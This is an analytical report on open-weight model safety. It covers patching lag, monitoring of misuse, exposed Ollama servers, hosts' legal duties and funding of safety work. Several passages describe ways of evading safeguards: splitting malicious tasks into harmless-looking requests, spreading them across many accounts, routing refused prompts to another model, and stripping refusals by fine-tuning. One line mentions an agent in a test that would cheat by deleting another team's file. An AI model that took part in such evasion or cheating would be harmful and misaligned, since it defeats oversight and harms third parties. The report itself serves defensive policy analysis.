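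The Ollama data offer a rough check on the assumed speed. The share of servers with unfixed software more than halved in seven months for one flaw and nearly halved in a year for another, but for the two oldest flaws it hardly fell or even rose. Assuming a steady rate of replacement may therefore be too optimistic in the long run, because some copies have no one maintaining them and new servers can start with old software.

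The effect on the use-weighted rate depends on how much use runs through private copies. If they account for 20% of use and every hosted service already has the fix, about 16% of use is still unprotected after six months. The unprotected share of attempted misuse could be much higher, because an attacker can choose to keep an unfixed copy.

### Security updates on phones

Phones have a similar problem, and researchers have studied it for longer. *Data Security on Mobile Devices* (2021) reports that cheap and mid-priced Android phones rarely receive updates. In May 2019, about 42% of Android users had a version from 2014 or earlier. That was roughly a billion devices without security updates.

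Part of the delay comes from a chain much like the one for derivatives. Google releases a new version of Android, and manufacturers such as Samsung then have to work it into their own modified versions. In 2017 Google separated the core of Android from the software specific to each device, so that manufacturers could update one without changing the other. Updates then reached more phones, especially in the United States.

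*Unveiling the Global Landscape of Android Security Updates* analysed 567,000 update records from 2014 to 2024, covering 904 devices in 98 countries, and found that timing also varied notably between manufacturers, types of device and regions. Data costs may contribute to the regional differences. *Security and Privacy Product Inclusion* (2024) mentions anecdotal reports to Google's Android team that some people delay or cancel security updates because they worry about using mobile data. A language model that fits on a phone can take up about a gigabyte, and updating it usually means downloading the whole file again.

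Open-weight models are in some ways harder to fix than cheap phones. A phone manufacturer can send an update straight to the device, while the developer of an open-weight model often doesn't know who has a copy. Phones also eventually break and get replaced, but a model file can last indefinitely.

A model's owner also often has less reason to install a fix than a phone's owner does, because the model's refusals protect other people. An unpatched phone puts its owner at risk, and the Android study estimates that attackers could exploit about 90% of the flaws on such phones without the owner doing anything.

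One advantage of open weights is that users don't depend on a single manufacturer. Anyone can publish a repaired version, and users can switch to another developer's model without buying new hardware if the model is small enough to run on what they have.

### Reasons to keep an old version

An update can make a model less safe, as happened with GPT-4o in April 2025. Anyone who waits before installing a new version has time to learn about such problems.

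New models can also break products that worked well. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes an application that passed all its tests with GPT-4-32k, but only 98% with GPT-4.1 and 97.3% with GPT-4.5-preview. Those results concern reliability rather than refusal, but an unexpected error in a medical or legal product can also do harm. Developers may not notice changes in either reliability or refusal. In Kim's data, only 4.5% of the messages attached to code changes mentioned an evaluation or tests.

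Local adaptations are especially hard to move to a new model. In the projects that Kim studied, replacing a model typically took six added lines of code if the product used only prompts, but almost 700 if it relied on a fine-tuned model. A project like Sunflower would also have to check that the new model handled Ugandan languages as well as the old one. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusal, so repeating the fine-tuning on the repaired model might undo part of the repair.

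Companies that have fine-tuned a hosted model may have no choice about updating. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models together with the model they are based on, which for GPT-4.1 will happen on 14 January 2027. On 6 January 2027, it will stop letting existing customers fine-tune models on its self-serve platform. Some of these customers may switch to open-weight models to keep control of their fine-tuned versions, and nobody will then be able to make them update.

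Another advantage of an unchanging copy is that its owner can test it once and rely on the results for as long as the weights and surrounding software stay the same. Anthropic acknowledges that retiring models takes them away from researchers who need them for comparisons and creates some safety risks.

A test covers only the weaknesses people knew to look for. If a clinic has checked a model's advice in the local language, keeping that model may be the best protection against ordinary mistakes. But a jailbreak discovered next year may work on the model for as long as the clinic uses it. The clinic could put a filter in front of the model and update the filter regularly. This would block some new attacks without changing the weights, but the clinic would still have to check that the filter let patients' questions through.

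## Who can monitor use

An outdated copy with a known weakness is more dangerous if nobody can see how people use it. Refusal applies to one request at a time, but monitoring can reveal misuse that is apparent only when requests are compared over weeks and across accounts. This requires someone to receive the requests, record them and check the records.

### What a monitoring team does

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the team that investigates misuse of Claude detects suspicious activity, investigates what the user was doing, tries to identify the user, bans the accounts, and then uses what it learned to strengthen the company's safeguards. Some leads come from outside the AI company. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a group in Cambodia that OpenAI began investigating after a tip from WhatsApp.

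Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case that shows why it matters to look at requests together. Someone in Iran was building tools to steal passwords from other Iranians. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests but was less reliable when the attacker split the work into small web development tasks. The attacker also spread the activity over free accounts in 16 one-person organisations. One product was a fake antivirus login page that sent passwords to the messaging app Telegram. Building a login page, connecting a form to Telegram and showing a page only to visitors from one country are all ordinary jobs, but together they make a phishing site.

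Weak signals can add up. Suppose, for illustration, that one account in 10,000 belongs to a phisher, and that each of five kinds of request is ten times as common among phishers as among other users. An account that makes one of these requests has about a 0.1% chance of belonging to a phisher. If the requests are independent, the chance rises to about 50% for an account that makes four of them and about 91% for one that makes all five.

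If the phisher makes each request from a different account, every account stays at 0.1% unless the provider can link the accounts, for example through a shared internet address. In practice, the evidence is also weaker than in this example, because an honest web developer who makes one of these requests is likely to make others.

The volume of prompts can also signal misuse. A question about a published software flaw is routine for a security team, but in May 2026 Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described the North Korean hacking group APT45 sending thousands of repetitive prompts about such flaws.

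Even a full record of requests can look harmless. Anthropic found that a Chinese app studio had used Claude to play more than 4,700 fake people on dating apps. These fake people chatted with at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The studio's instructions to the model looked like those for an ordinary role-playing product, and no single conversation showed that the apps charged users for messages and advertised the fake people as real.

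Monitoring also usually detects misuse only after the model has given its first answers, which the provider cannot take back. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for weapons and split the work across sessions to hide its purpose. The group test-fired a guided rocket, which apparently failed, and asked Claude why within hours. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the group had already built simulation tools that work without Claude.

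### What each party can see

| Channel | Who can see the requests | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | The developer | Who is behind a reseller or a stolen account, and what the user does elsewhere |
| Another company's host | The host, but not the model's developer | Which person sent a request through a customer's product |
| A local business's product | The business and whoever runs the model for it | The business can't see what its users do elsewhere |
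| A self-run copy | Whoever runs the copy | Nobody outside sees anything |

A developer can monitor its own service better than anyone else can, because it receives every prompt along with account details and internet addresses. But people who misuse the service can make it harder to tell who is sending the prompts. Google describes relay software that pools accounts from several AI companies, so one person's requests can arrive through many accounts. Resellers can also put many people on one account. Anthropic found one account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Stolen access keys are even harder to detect, because the activity appears to come from the rightful owner. One political hacker used stolen keys to run a campaign for a month.

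Some business customers get zero data retention, meaning the provider doesn't keep their prompts and answers. Mozilla lists it among the features that closed providers bundle by default. This policy protects trade secrets and medical records, but it also removes most of the data that monitoring depends on.

In May 2026, Anthropic discovered a platform that used such a service to give dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't operate. One project aimed to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The platform's developer had also built a mechanism to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse.

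Anthropic found the platform after its biology filter blocked a request that would normally have gone through it. The company banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. Anthropic doesn't claim the scientists meant harm, and similar research can help people develop vaccines. The case still shows how a platform can get around refusal, monitoring and a ban with tools that ordinary businesses also use.

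When another company hosts an open-weight model, the model's developer doesn't see the requests and can't ban anyone. The host can do both, but its customer is often a business with thousands of users of its own. Unless the business passes on some identifier for each user, the host sees all their requests under one account.

A local business may be best placed to notice misuse of its product. The makers of a farming service in Uganda know its languages and purpose, so repeated requests to write messages posing as a bank would stand out. About half of developers use both open and closed models, and a business that splits a task between the two may be the only party that sees the whole task. But a small company may not keep logs, or may have nobody to read them.

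Only whoever runs a model on their own computers can monitor its use. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the country's intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. It could produce a dossier on any phone number without requiring a court order. Anthropic banned the consultant, but the ban didn't affect the platform because it runs on local models on the agency's computers. Anthropic could see the consultant's requests for help with the software but cannot see how the agency uses it.

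### What developers' misuse reports show

All three companies report cases involving China and Russia. Anthropic's cases from December 2025 to August 2026 include weapons work in China, Russia and Yemen, surveillance in China, Iran and Mali, and influence operations from Russia, Iran, Turkey and several other places. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers scams from Cambodia and influence operations from China and Russia. Google's May edition describes hacking groups linked to China, North Korea and Russia.

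These lists can't show which countries misuse AI most, because Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases and searches some places more closely than others. In one search, it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A similar search of activity at American universities would probably also find research with dangerous uses.

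Access rules add to this bias. Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer their services in China, so anyone there who uses Claude or ChatGPT is breaking the rules, whatever they ask. In two of its biology cases, Anthropic banned the accounts for getting around these restrictions.

Larger samples have a similar problem. Anthropic separately examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. It included only accounts with enough detail for a thorough assessment, so the sample probably over-represents attackers who did much of their work with Claude.

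The reports are more informative about how people combine models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had already described the practice as becoming more common. A Russian operation, for example, used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed to be for other companies' video models. The Chinese dating studio used Claude for conversation, a smaller model for suggested replies and a third for pictures. A Chinese military researcher used Claude to build software for choosing air defence targets and connected it to a model on a private network.

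OpenAI's account of a user linked to Chinese law enforcement shows what one provider can miss. In October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

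In other reports, the user described teams that used locally run models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI couldn't confirm this, though it found social media posts that matched parts of the Takaichi plan. If the user had also polished the progress report with a local model, OpenAI would have seen a refused request and might have concluded that the refusal had worked.

Actors with access to local models don't always use them. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two Chinese groups that used ChatGPT to produce posts criticising American technology policy. OpenAI says it can't tell why they chose an American model. It also can't tell how many similar groups chose a Chinese one.

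Developers' reports cover what people did on the company's own service, plus whatever investigators could find elsewhere, so their main gap is activity outside that service. Once an influence operation goes live, Anthropic can no longer see it directly and relies on public sources and other companies. OpenAI couldn't check the Cambodian scammers' own figures for their earnings.

Google has a wider view because its subsidiary Mandiant investigates break-ins, including attacks that used other companies' models. In May, Google reported that criminals had written code that exploited a previously unknown software flaw to bypass two-factor login. Google was highly confident that they had used AI, partly because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score, but it didn't believe the model was Gemini. Such evidence can show that AI was used without showing which model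 it was or whether it ran on a private computer. Google's November report also covers both Gemini and other companies' tools.

For the same reason, the number of reported cases is a poor measure of progress. If a company bans more people and they switch to private copies, its later reports may contain fewer cases even though total misuse hasn't changed. The reports therefore can't be used to work out the share of misuse in each channel, which is necessary for calculating a use-weighted rate for attempted misuse.

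### Scanning for self-run models

Researchers can find some self-run models without seeing what people ask them. *Silent Brothers*, published by the security company SentinelOne in January 2026, reports that its researchers and others from Censys, which maps devices on the internet, found 175,108 Ollama servers that anyone could reach, in 130 countries, over 293 days. Nearly a third were in China, according to SC Media's *Internet-exposed Ollama AI servers widespread*.

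That total counts every server the scan detected, including the 36% that appeared only once. A core of about 23,000 servers accounted for most of the observations. Xu and colleagues' average of about 13,000 servers a day is a better guide to how many are reachable at any one time.

The models varied much less than the locations. Llama was the most common family, followed by Qwen2 and Gemma2. Formats with 4 bits per weight made up 72% of those observed, and 48% of servers had a model in the Q4_K_M format. That format hardly changed refusal rates in Kadadekar's tests, so many of these copies may refuse almost as often as the original models, even though no outside provider monitors their use.

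About 48% of the servers offered tool calling, which lets a model run code or operate other software. On at least 201 servers, or 0.1%, the model had standard instructions to ignore its safety training. The true number is probably higher, because the scan could read instructions on only some servers. The scan would also miss a model whose maker had changed its weights so that it no longer refuses requests.

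Another problem with an open server is that the person using the model may not be the person running it. A stranger can use it to write thousands of scam messages while the owner pays for the electricity. Stopping this often depends on finding the owner, but the researchers couldn't classify the networks of 16% to 19% of the servers. Many others were on home internet connections, where no hosting company can switch off the machine.

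The scan counts servers open to misuse and doesn't measure how many were misused. It also leaves out most private use. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, so the scan misses copies whose owners haven't changed that setting. It also misses copies on phones, inside company networks and in other software. The 175,000 servers are therefore neither a full count nor a random sample of self-run models.

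### What hosts promise and what the law requires

Public evidence on how closely hosts of open-weight models monitor their customers is scarce. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish reports mainly about their own services, and comparable reports from companies that host other developers' models are hard to find. Hosts' terms typically forbid illegal or harmful use, but forbidding it doesn't commit the host to checking for it. Some hosts advertise that they keep no records. Fireworks, for instance, told customers in its 2025 documentation that it didn't store prompts or answers from open models unless the customer opted in. A company that processes legal files, as JibuDocs does, has good reason to want a host that keeps no records.

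The EU's AI Act doesn't impose a general duty on hosts to look for misuse. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to providers of the most capable ones, which it classes as posing systemic risk. These providers must assess and reduce the risks, and track and report serious incidents, even if they publish the weights. A host that serves someone else's model unchanged doesn't normally count as its provider.

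Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, someone who modifies a model generally becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning usually takes far less. For a given model, computing power grows roughly with the number of tokens in the training data. If a model was first trained on 15 trillion tokens and a company fine-tunes it on 100 million, the company uses about 1/150,000 of the original computing power.

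A threshold based on computing power spares small developers a lot of paperwork, but it is a poor guide to safety. Fine-tuning on a small dataset can weaken a model's refusals or be used to remove them deliberately, and either would usually take far less computing power than the one-third threshold. Even above the threshold, the modifier's duties for most models concern documentation, copyright and training data, cover only the modification, and don't require the company to monitor its users.

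The Act will require businesses that use AI for high-risk purposes, such as recruitment and credit scoring, to monitor how the system works and keep the logs they control for at least six months. The main purpose is to detect faults and unfair results, though the logs could also help reveal misuse.

Other laws focus on what a provider must do after it finds illegal material or activity. US federal law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material that they know about but doesn't require them to search for it. Under China's 2023 rules for public generative AI services, a provider that discovers a user breaking the law must keep records, report the case to the authorities, and act against the user, for example by suspending the service.

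### Privacy and other costs

Whether such a reporting duty protects people depends on what the law forbids. Anthropic found that a Chinese city's cyber police used Claude to help track politically sensitive incidents and an overseas dissident's account. Chat logs from an AI provider would be useful to a unit like that. Someone in China who wants to ask about a banned protest is therefore safer with a private copy of a model, as a criminal is, because no provider has logs to hand over.

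Monitoring by companies has drawbacks in democracies too. Anthropic examined scientists' grant applications and progress reports to investigate its biology cases, and it shared findings from at least one case with governments. It says researchers inadvertently disclose secrets that can help governments prepare for biological threats. Anthropic sensibly withheld the names of people, institutions and countries because identifying them could put the scientists at risk, but the scientists had no say in that decision.

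Most of the people a monitor flags may be innocent. Suppose 100 of a service's one million users are planning serious harm, and an automatic monitor catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. That is about 10,000 innocent people, so fewer than one in 100 flagged users is planning harm. The company then has to read thousands of innocent people's conversations, ban flagged users without checking, or raise the threshold for flagging and miss more of the real cases.

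These errors are likely to be worse in languages with little training data. Nikkumbh and colleagues used an automatic classifier that matched their own judgments too rarely in Swahili. A monitor with the same weakness could miss a scam in Swahili and flag a harmless joke. Translating everything into English first would help a little, but slang and code words often lose their meaning in translation.

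Some signals depend less on language, such as many accounts with the same internet address or identical messages sent at regular intervals. OpenAI and Anthropic have caught operations in Indonesian, Persian and Syrian Arabic. Those cases are little evidence of how well the companies detect operations in smaller languages such as Luganda, and the companies don't publish detection rates by language.

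Monitoring can also drive away legitimate users whose work looks suspicious. Hanna Foerster, who studies computer science at Cambridge, told Hall that some providers offer special access for research on defending computer systems. Academics who study attacks find such access much harder to get, and open models give them an alternative.

A filter can provide some protection without storing conversations by checking each request and then deleting it. Comparing requests over time requires keeping some record, but this could be a risk score for each account instead of the full text. A score reveals less about the user, but it also gives investigators less evidence and makes it harder for a user to challenge a mistaken ban.

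Anthropic argues that providing advanced biology help safely requires checking who the user is and retaining some data. Its toxin cases support this, because the requests alone weren't enough to tell whether the work would lead to medicines or poisons. The argument is weaker for everyday conversations, where the possible harm is usually smaller and the content often more personal.

Extending monitoring to copies that people run themselves would require software on their computers to report what they ask the model. That would be more intrusive than anything a hosted service does now. It would also do little to stop determined misuse, since anyone who can run an open-weight model can choose software that doesn't report.

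## Where alignment effort pays off

When people run their own copy of a model, nobody else can monitor it, but most people use AI through free apps instead. A developer or funder with limited money has to choose whether to improve the safety of those copies or of the apps, and the choice depends on which harms they count.

### A worked example

Suppose people reach AI through four channels, with these invented numbers:

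| Channel | Refusal rate (%) | Share of all use (%) | Share of attempted misuse (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading hosted service | 98 | 40 | 10 |
| Cheap hosted app | 90 | 40 | 20 |
| Other companies' hosts | 80 | 15 | 20 |
| Self-run copies | 50 | 5 | 50 |

Weighting each refusal rate by the channel's share of all use gives

S = 0.40 × 98 + 0.40 × 90 + 0.15 × 80 + 0.05 × 50 = 89.7%

Weighting by attempted misuse instead gives 68.8%. The models are the same in both calculations, but the results differ because people who want to do harm prefer the channels with weaker protection.

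The gain from improving a channel is its share of use multiplied by the rise in its refusal rate. Raising the cheap app's refusal rate from 90% to 95% adds 2 points to the use-weighted rate if the funder counts all use, but only 1 point if the funder counts only attempted misuse. Raising the rate for self-run copies from 50% to 60% adds 0.5 points if all use counts and 5 points if only attempted misuse does. The app is therefore the better investment for protecting the average request, but improving self-run copies does more to stop attackers.

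This still assumes that an attacker tries once and gives up. Suppose instead that everyone refused on another channel tries again on a self-run copy, which refuses half of them. Then only 47% of attackers end up without an answer. Improving the app would raise that share by half a percentage point, while improving the copies would raise it by more than nine.

The example leaves out cost and feasibility, which often favour the app. A company can add a filter to its own service in weeks. People who misuse self-run copies can choose which copy to run, so they can avoid one with better refusals or strip the refusals out. Raising the average refusal rate of self-run copies may therefore have no effect on the people it is meant to stop.

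### Safer base models

One proposal is to concentrate alignment effort on a few base models. It assumes that most other models are derived from these few and that derivatives keep much of their base model's safety. If both assumptions hold, one round of safety training improves thousands of products whose developers never consider what a model should refuse.

The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) supports the first premise. It cites data showing that about 200 models, or 0.01% of those on Hugging Face, account for nearly half of all downloads, and warns that upstream developers' decisions become defaults for those who build on their models. The organisation, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, draws a different conclusion, that developers should publish their data and code so that others can audit and change those defaults.

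The second premise is weaker, because published derivatives of the same base model can differ in refusal rate by 20 or 30 percentage points. But their average stays fairly close to the base's rate, so a safer base should still help. If a base refuses 60% of harmful requests and its derivatives keep nine tenths of that on average, they refuse 54% on average. Raising the base to 80% would raise that average to 72% if the extra refusals survived as well as the old ones did, which nobody has shown.

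A safer base model also helps only those who switch to it. Developers who buy access to models switch quickly. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that 81% of the tokens on its gateway in July ran on models that were not there six months earlier. People who run their own copies often keep them for years, so safer base models would reach hosted products long before they replaced the copies that matter most for misuse.

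### Who would pay for them

Cheap models earn little money relative to their use. Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* describes a study by Frank Nagle of MIT and Daniel Yue of Georgia Tech, who tracked OpenRouter from May to September 2025. Open models accounted for about 20% of the tokens but 4% of the revenue. OpenRouter handles roughly 1% of the world's spending on running AI models, so these shares may not hold elsewhere.

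Similarly, open-weight models accounted for 36% of tokens and 8.6% of spending on Vercel in July 2026. Vercel counts only models from four Chinese developers as open-weight, and it calculates spending from list prices. On both platforms, spending per token was about six times as high for the other models.

This matters because safety training is largely a fixed cost, which a developer pays once per model however many people use it. If every developer spent 5% of revenue on safety, the OpenRouter shares imply that for every $1,000 customers paid in total, closed developers would spend $48 on safety and open developers $2.

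An open model's developer may not receive even that revenue. Another company can host the weights and keep the fee, much as Red Hat built a business on the free Linux operating system. The Open Source Initiative notes that maintainers of widely used models may lack the resources to sustain them. Refusal also mainly protects people who are not the developer's customers.

Safety work is still possible when revenue is low. Google can pay for Gemma from its other businesses, and some open-weight developers now charge more. Moonshot and Z.ai accounted for over 90% of the growth in open-weight spending on Vercel in July, while charging more than eleven times DeepSeek's price per token. Yet Kimi K3, the model behind much of Moonshot's growth, did badly in government tests of its safeguards. More money evidently isn't enough to produce good safeguards if customers don't ask for safety.

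Public money could fill the funding gap, but probably not from the countries that depend most on cheap models. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* notes that high public debt leaves many of their governments little room for expensive AI policies. A more realistic funder is a rich government, foundation or large company that treats the safety of a popular base model as shared infrastructure. A grant could require the developer to publish results from refusal tests in several languages, which would show whether the money had achieved anything.

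### Safety that outlasts retraining

Another way to protect derivatives is to make a model's safety harder to remove. The leading candidate is filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data, which Tse and colleagues rank among the most durable methods.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) is the strongest evidence for this idea. The researchers filtered the pretraining data, then tried to restore the models' knowledge relevant to biological threats through further training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens, more than earlier studies had tried. They were the most resistant in every comparison but one. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles weakened safeguards added after pretraining but did not change the filtered models' scores on the dangerous material. Combining filtering with those safeguards gave even stronger protection.

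The resistance had limits. Attacks that manipulate a model's internal signals, rather than its input, worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions. Also, 300 million tokens is small by pretraining standards, equal to 1/50,000 of the data for a model trained on 15 trillion tokens. A well-funded team could use more, although it would first have to find enough of the dangerous material.

A more serious objection is that the proposal's weakest premise is that developers can filter out dangerous knowledge while keeping useful knowledge. Some laboratory methods appear in relatively few documents, so a developer can leave them out without losing much useful knowledge. But writing malicious software takes mostly the same skills as writing any software, and a model that can draft a polite letter from a bank can draft a fraudulent one. A user can also paste in a missing document and ask the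 model to explain it.

Advocates can reply that filtering is worthwhile even if it doesn't cover every harm. It is best suited to rare and severe harms, where a single successful attacker matters most. Suppose that, in the worked example, a fifth of the attempted misuse on self-run copies needed knowledge that the developer could filter out, and half of those attempts now succeed. Blocking them all would add 5 points to the rate for attempted misuse, as much as a ten-point rise in refusal would. An attacker who stripped the model's safeguards would remove its refusals but would not restore the missing knowledge.

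This gain would come slowly, because attackers can still use older models with unfiltered knowledge. It would grow only as new models improved enough that attackers gave up something important by staying with old ones. Every capable developer would also have to filter, since a single unfiltered release would give attackers an alternative. Filtering would therefore help mainly in the long term, but a developer that waits to filter until the danger is obvious will already have released the knowledge.

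### Hosts, hubs and makers of compressed versions

Companies that handle other developers' models after release could act sooner. A host can add filters, a hub such as Hugging Face can show test results next to the download button, and the maker of a compressed version can choose a format that preserves refusal. The case for working through these companies depends on most users getting models from a few of them and keeping the defaults.

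There is some evidence for both assumptions. Nearly half of the exposed Ollama servers in SentinelOne's scan had a model in the same 4-bit format, which barely changed refusal in tests. A few people choosing a format sensibly can therefore affect a great many copies. In the worked example, raising the refusal rate of other companies' hosts from 80% to 90% would raise the average refusal rate by 1.5 percentage points when weighted by all use and by 2 when weighted by attempted misuse, so it helps with both kinds of harm.

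Testing would also be fairly cheap. If a hub sent 200 requests to each of its 1,000 most used chat models and received answers of 500 tokens, the answers would total 100 million tokens. They would cost about $23 at 23 cents per million tokens, the average price of open models in Nagle and Yue's data. Loading a thousand different models would cost more, and having fluent speakers check the answers in many languages would cost far more, but the total would still be small for a large company. In Mozilla's survey, 18% of developers said that difficulty evaluating or comparing models was an obstacle to using open ones, so published results would meet an existing need.

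But customers can leave a strict intermediary. Switching models on Vercel takes one line of code. Among thousands of teams that processed more than ten million tokens in both June and July 2026, three in four changed at least a tenth of their model mix. A host whose filter blocked useful work could lose those customers within days.

Publishing test results doesn't block anything, so it carries little of this risk. For hosts, the risk depends on how often a filter makes mistakes. A host could let customers turn the filter off if they have a good reason. People who want to do harm would go elsewhere, but many honest businesses would probably keep a filter that rarely interfered with their work.

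This approach assumes that intermediaries want to test the models they distribute, which is doubtful. Hugging Face, Together AI, Fireworks, Ollama and Unsloth, which publishes compressed models, signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against restricting open models. The signatories argue that wide access lets many researchers find weaknesses and develop safeguards, and they ask the government to invest in shared evaluation tools. The letter doesn't commit any of them to such testing. A company that believes openness makes AI safer could support that belief by publishing tests of the models it distributes.

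### Making the safer model the one people choose

All of these proposals try to make models safer without changing which ones people use. Another approach is to move people to safer models by making those models cheap and good in local languages.

Munga thinks African developers would use American models if those were competitive, and notes that in 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the US Senate that America had to win the race for adoption as well as innovation. Nagle suggests that the United States might benefit from investing in leading open models, because countries without much money will use whatever is available. Both are concerned with American influence. Neither claims that American models are safer, and tests of open models give no reason to assume they are. For safety, the aim would have to be a model that does well in refusal tests, whichever country it comes from.

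Some customers switch models because of price. DeepSeek handled less than 1% of Vercel's tokens in April 2026 and a quarter in July, while Google's share fell from almost 40% to 11%. Yet Nagle and Yue found that OpenRouter's customers could have cut their costs by more than 70% by switching to open models that performed better, but most did not switch. Some had built products around a closed model, which made switching expensive, and others worried about security or reliability.

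Vercel's explanation, which fits both findings, is that customers first decide how capable a model their task needs and then choose on price among the models that are good enough. A safer model would therefore win few customers by being slightly cheaper than the leading models, and would have to compete on price with the cheapest model that is good enough for the task.

Some of the developers that do best in safety tests barely compete in the market for very cheap models. Anthropic's least expensive model, Haiku 4.5, costs about two thirds of the average price per token on Vercel, while OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano costs a sixth of the average and DeepSeek's V4 Flash a sixteenth. Customers who want a very cheap model can therefore stay with OpenAI but have to leave Anthropic. OpenAI's results suggest that a developer can make a less expensive model nearly as safe as its best one, so the obstacle to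 offering safe, very cheap models may be commercial rather than technical.

If a quarter of the cheap app's use in the worked example moved to the leading service, the use-weighted refusal rate would rise by only 0.8 points. The rate weighted by attempted misuse would hardly change, because people planning harm have no reason to switch. The benefit for ordinary users could be much larger if the safer model also gave more accurate answers in their language about medicine or farming.

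If people choose a model on price and language, a developer gains nothing from making its model safe, and a rival that skips the safety work can charge less. A large buyer, such as a health ministry or a mobile network that supplies an assistant to millions of people, could change that by making a minimum score in local-language safety tests a condition of the contract. The developer would then have a reason to pay for safety training even if individual users never asked for it.

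### Defences outside the model

Someone who expects model safeguards to fail will put more effort into what surrounds the model. Avijit Ghosh likewise emphasizes the whole system around a model. Hanna Foerster, the Cambridge researcher, told Hall that much of the danger lies in the "harness", the software that turns a chatbot into an agent able to read files or run code.

In Gray Swan's storage test, limiting the agent's permissions to its own team's files would have stopped it from deleting another team's file, however inclined it was to cheat. A small business can set such permissions without retraining the model or knowing who made it.

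The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this idea to society as a whole in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the user wants it for marketing or phishing, so they argue that the main defences against misuse belong downstream of the model, such as in email systems and web browsers. They call the broader goal resilience, meaning that many institutions can absorb a failure and society doesn't depend on any single safeguard.

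In the worked example, 10.3% of harmful test requests get through when weighted by all use, and 31.2% when weighted by attempted misuse. If better defences outside the model prevented a fifth of the resulting harm, the effect would be equivalent to cutting the first rate by about 2 points and the second by about 6. That is slightly more than the better of the two original improvements achieves on either measure. Defences outside the model can have this effect because they work against every channel, including copies that nobody can find.

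But a fifth may be optimistic for some harms. Banks can reverse a payment, and a company can restore a deleted file from a backup. A new pathogen has no comparable remedy, and physical defences such as vaccines take time. Companies that make DNA to order might stop an attack earlier by checking what customers want to build, but a determined attacker will look for a supplier that doesn't check.

Resilience also depends on having the necessary institutions where people need them. This is the condition least likely to hold in countries that adopt cheap models for lack of money, because the same shortage affects their banks, hospitals and police. A new user in a poor country may have an old phone without security updates and no realistic way to recover stolen savings. Some work done elsewhere can still help. If a messaging company improves its scam detection, customers everywhere can benefit,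 provided the detection works in their languages.

### Restricting the most capable weights

Some harms are hard to defend against once a model is public, so some people want to control which weights are released. This became a major dispute in July 2026, after reports that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

The loudest response came from the technology industry. By early August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed the letter published by Microsoft. The signatories accept that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They oppose a ban on open models, arguing that defenders need models as capable as those of attackers and that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. In June, Lambert and Xu (2026) had already warned in *Banning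 Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* that the government might accidentally ban open models through broader rules.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, doesn't support a ban on open models either, though he is often cast as their main opponent. In *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026), he calls models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He worries that powerful open weights are hard to guard or monitor and impossible to withdraw. He argues that banning American businesses from using them would do little about this, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the users he worries about.

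He proposes three other measures, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026): tighter controls on chips for authoritarian governments, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing for sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. Mandatory testing could restrict releases if developers had to hold back models that failed. Z.ai's joint framework with Concordia AI reflects part of the same principle, since it recommends using the worst case to decide whether to release a model.

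The case for restriction depends on several premises:

- Some models can do enough harm to outweigh the benefits of releasing their weights.
- Tests can identify those models before release.
- The rule reaches the developers who would otherwise release them.
- Attackers can't get an equally capable model elsewhere.

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, objects to the last two. He told Hall that once capable models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to keep comparable abilities from malicious people elsewhere. He also opposes leaving the most powerful systems to a few companies. His first point is a very strong argument against a purely American rule, which would not have stopped the release of any of the Chinese models that lead on OpenRouter.

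The natural reply is to seek agreement with China on restricting releases. Even a temporary restriction could be useful. If it delayed the release of a dangerous ability by six months, software companies could use the closed model to find and fix flaws before attackers had their own copy. But the benefit depends on how many flaws they fix in that time, and many of the systems at risk receive fixes slowly.

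David Sacks, the former White House adviser, has a different objection. He accuses Anthropic of using fear of AI to win rules that only Anthropic can easily meet, which would shut out smaller companies and open models (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) also notes that closed developers stand to benefit if open models face more scrutiny. The two companies soon diverged, however, when OpenAI signed the letter and Anthropic did not, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

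A commercial motive is a good reason to examine a proposed rule closely, but it doesn't show that the risk is imaginary. Much of Sacks's objection is about cost, which the design of a rule can address. A requirement that applied only to models above a high level of measured ability would exempt nearly everyone who adapts a small model. If a public body ran the tests, a new developer would not need its own team of specialists.

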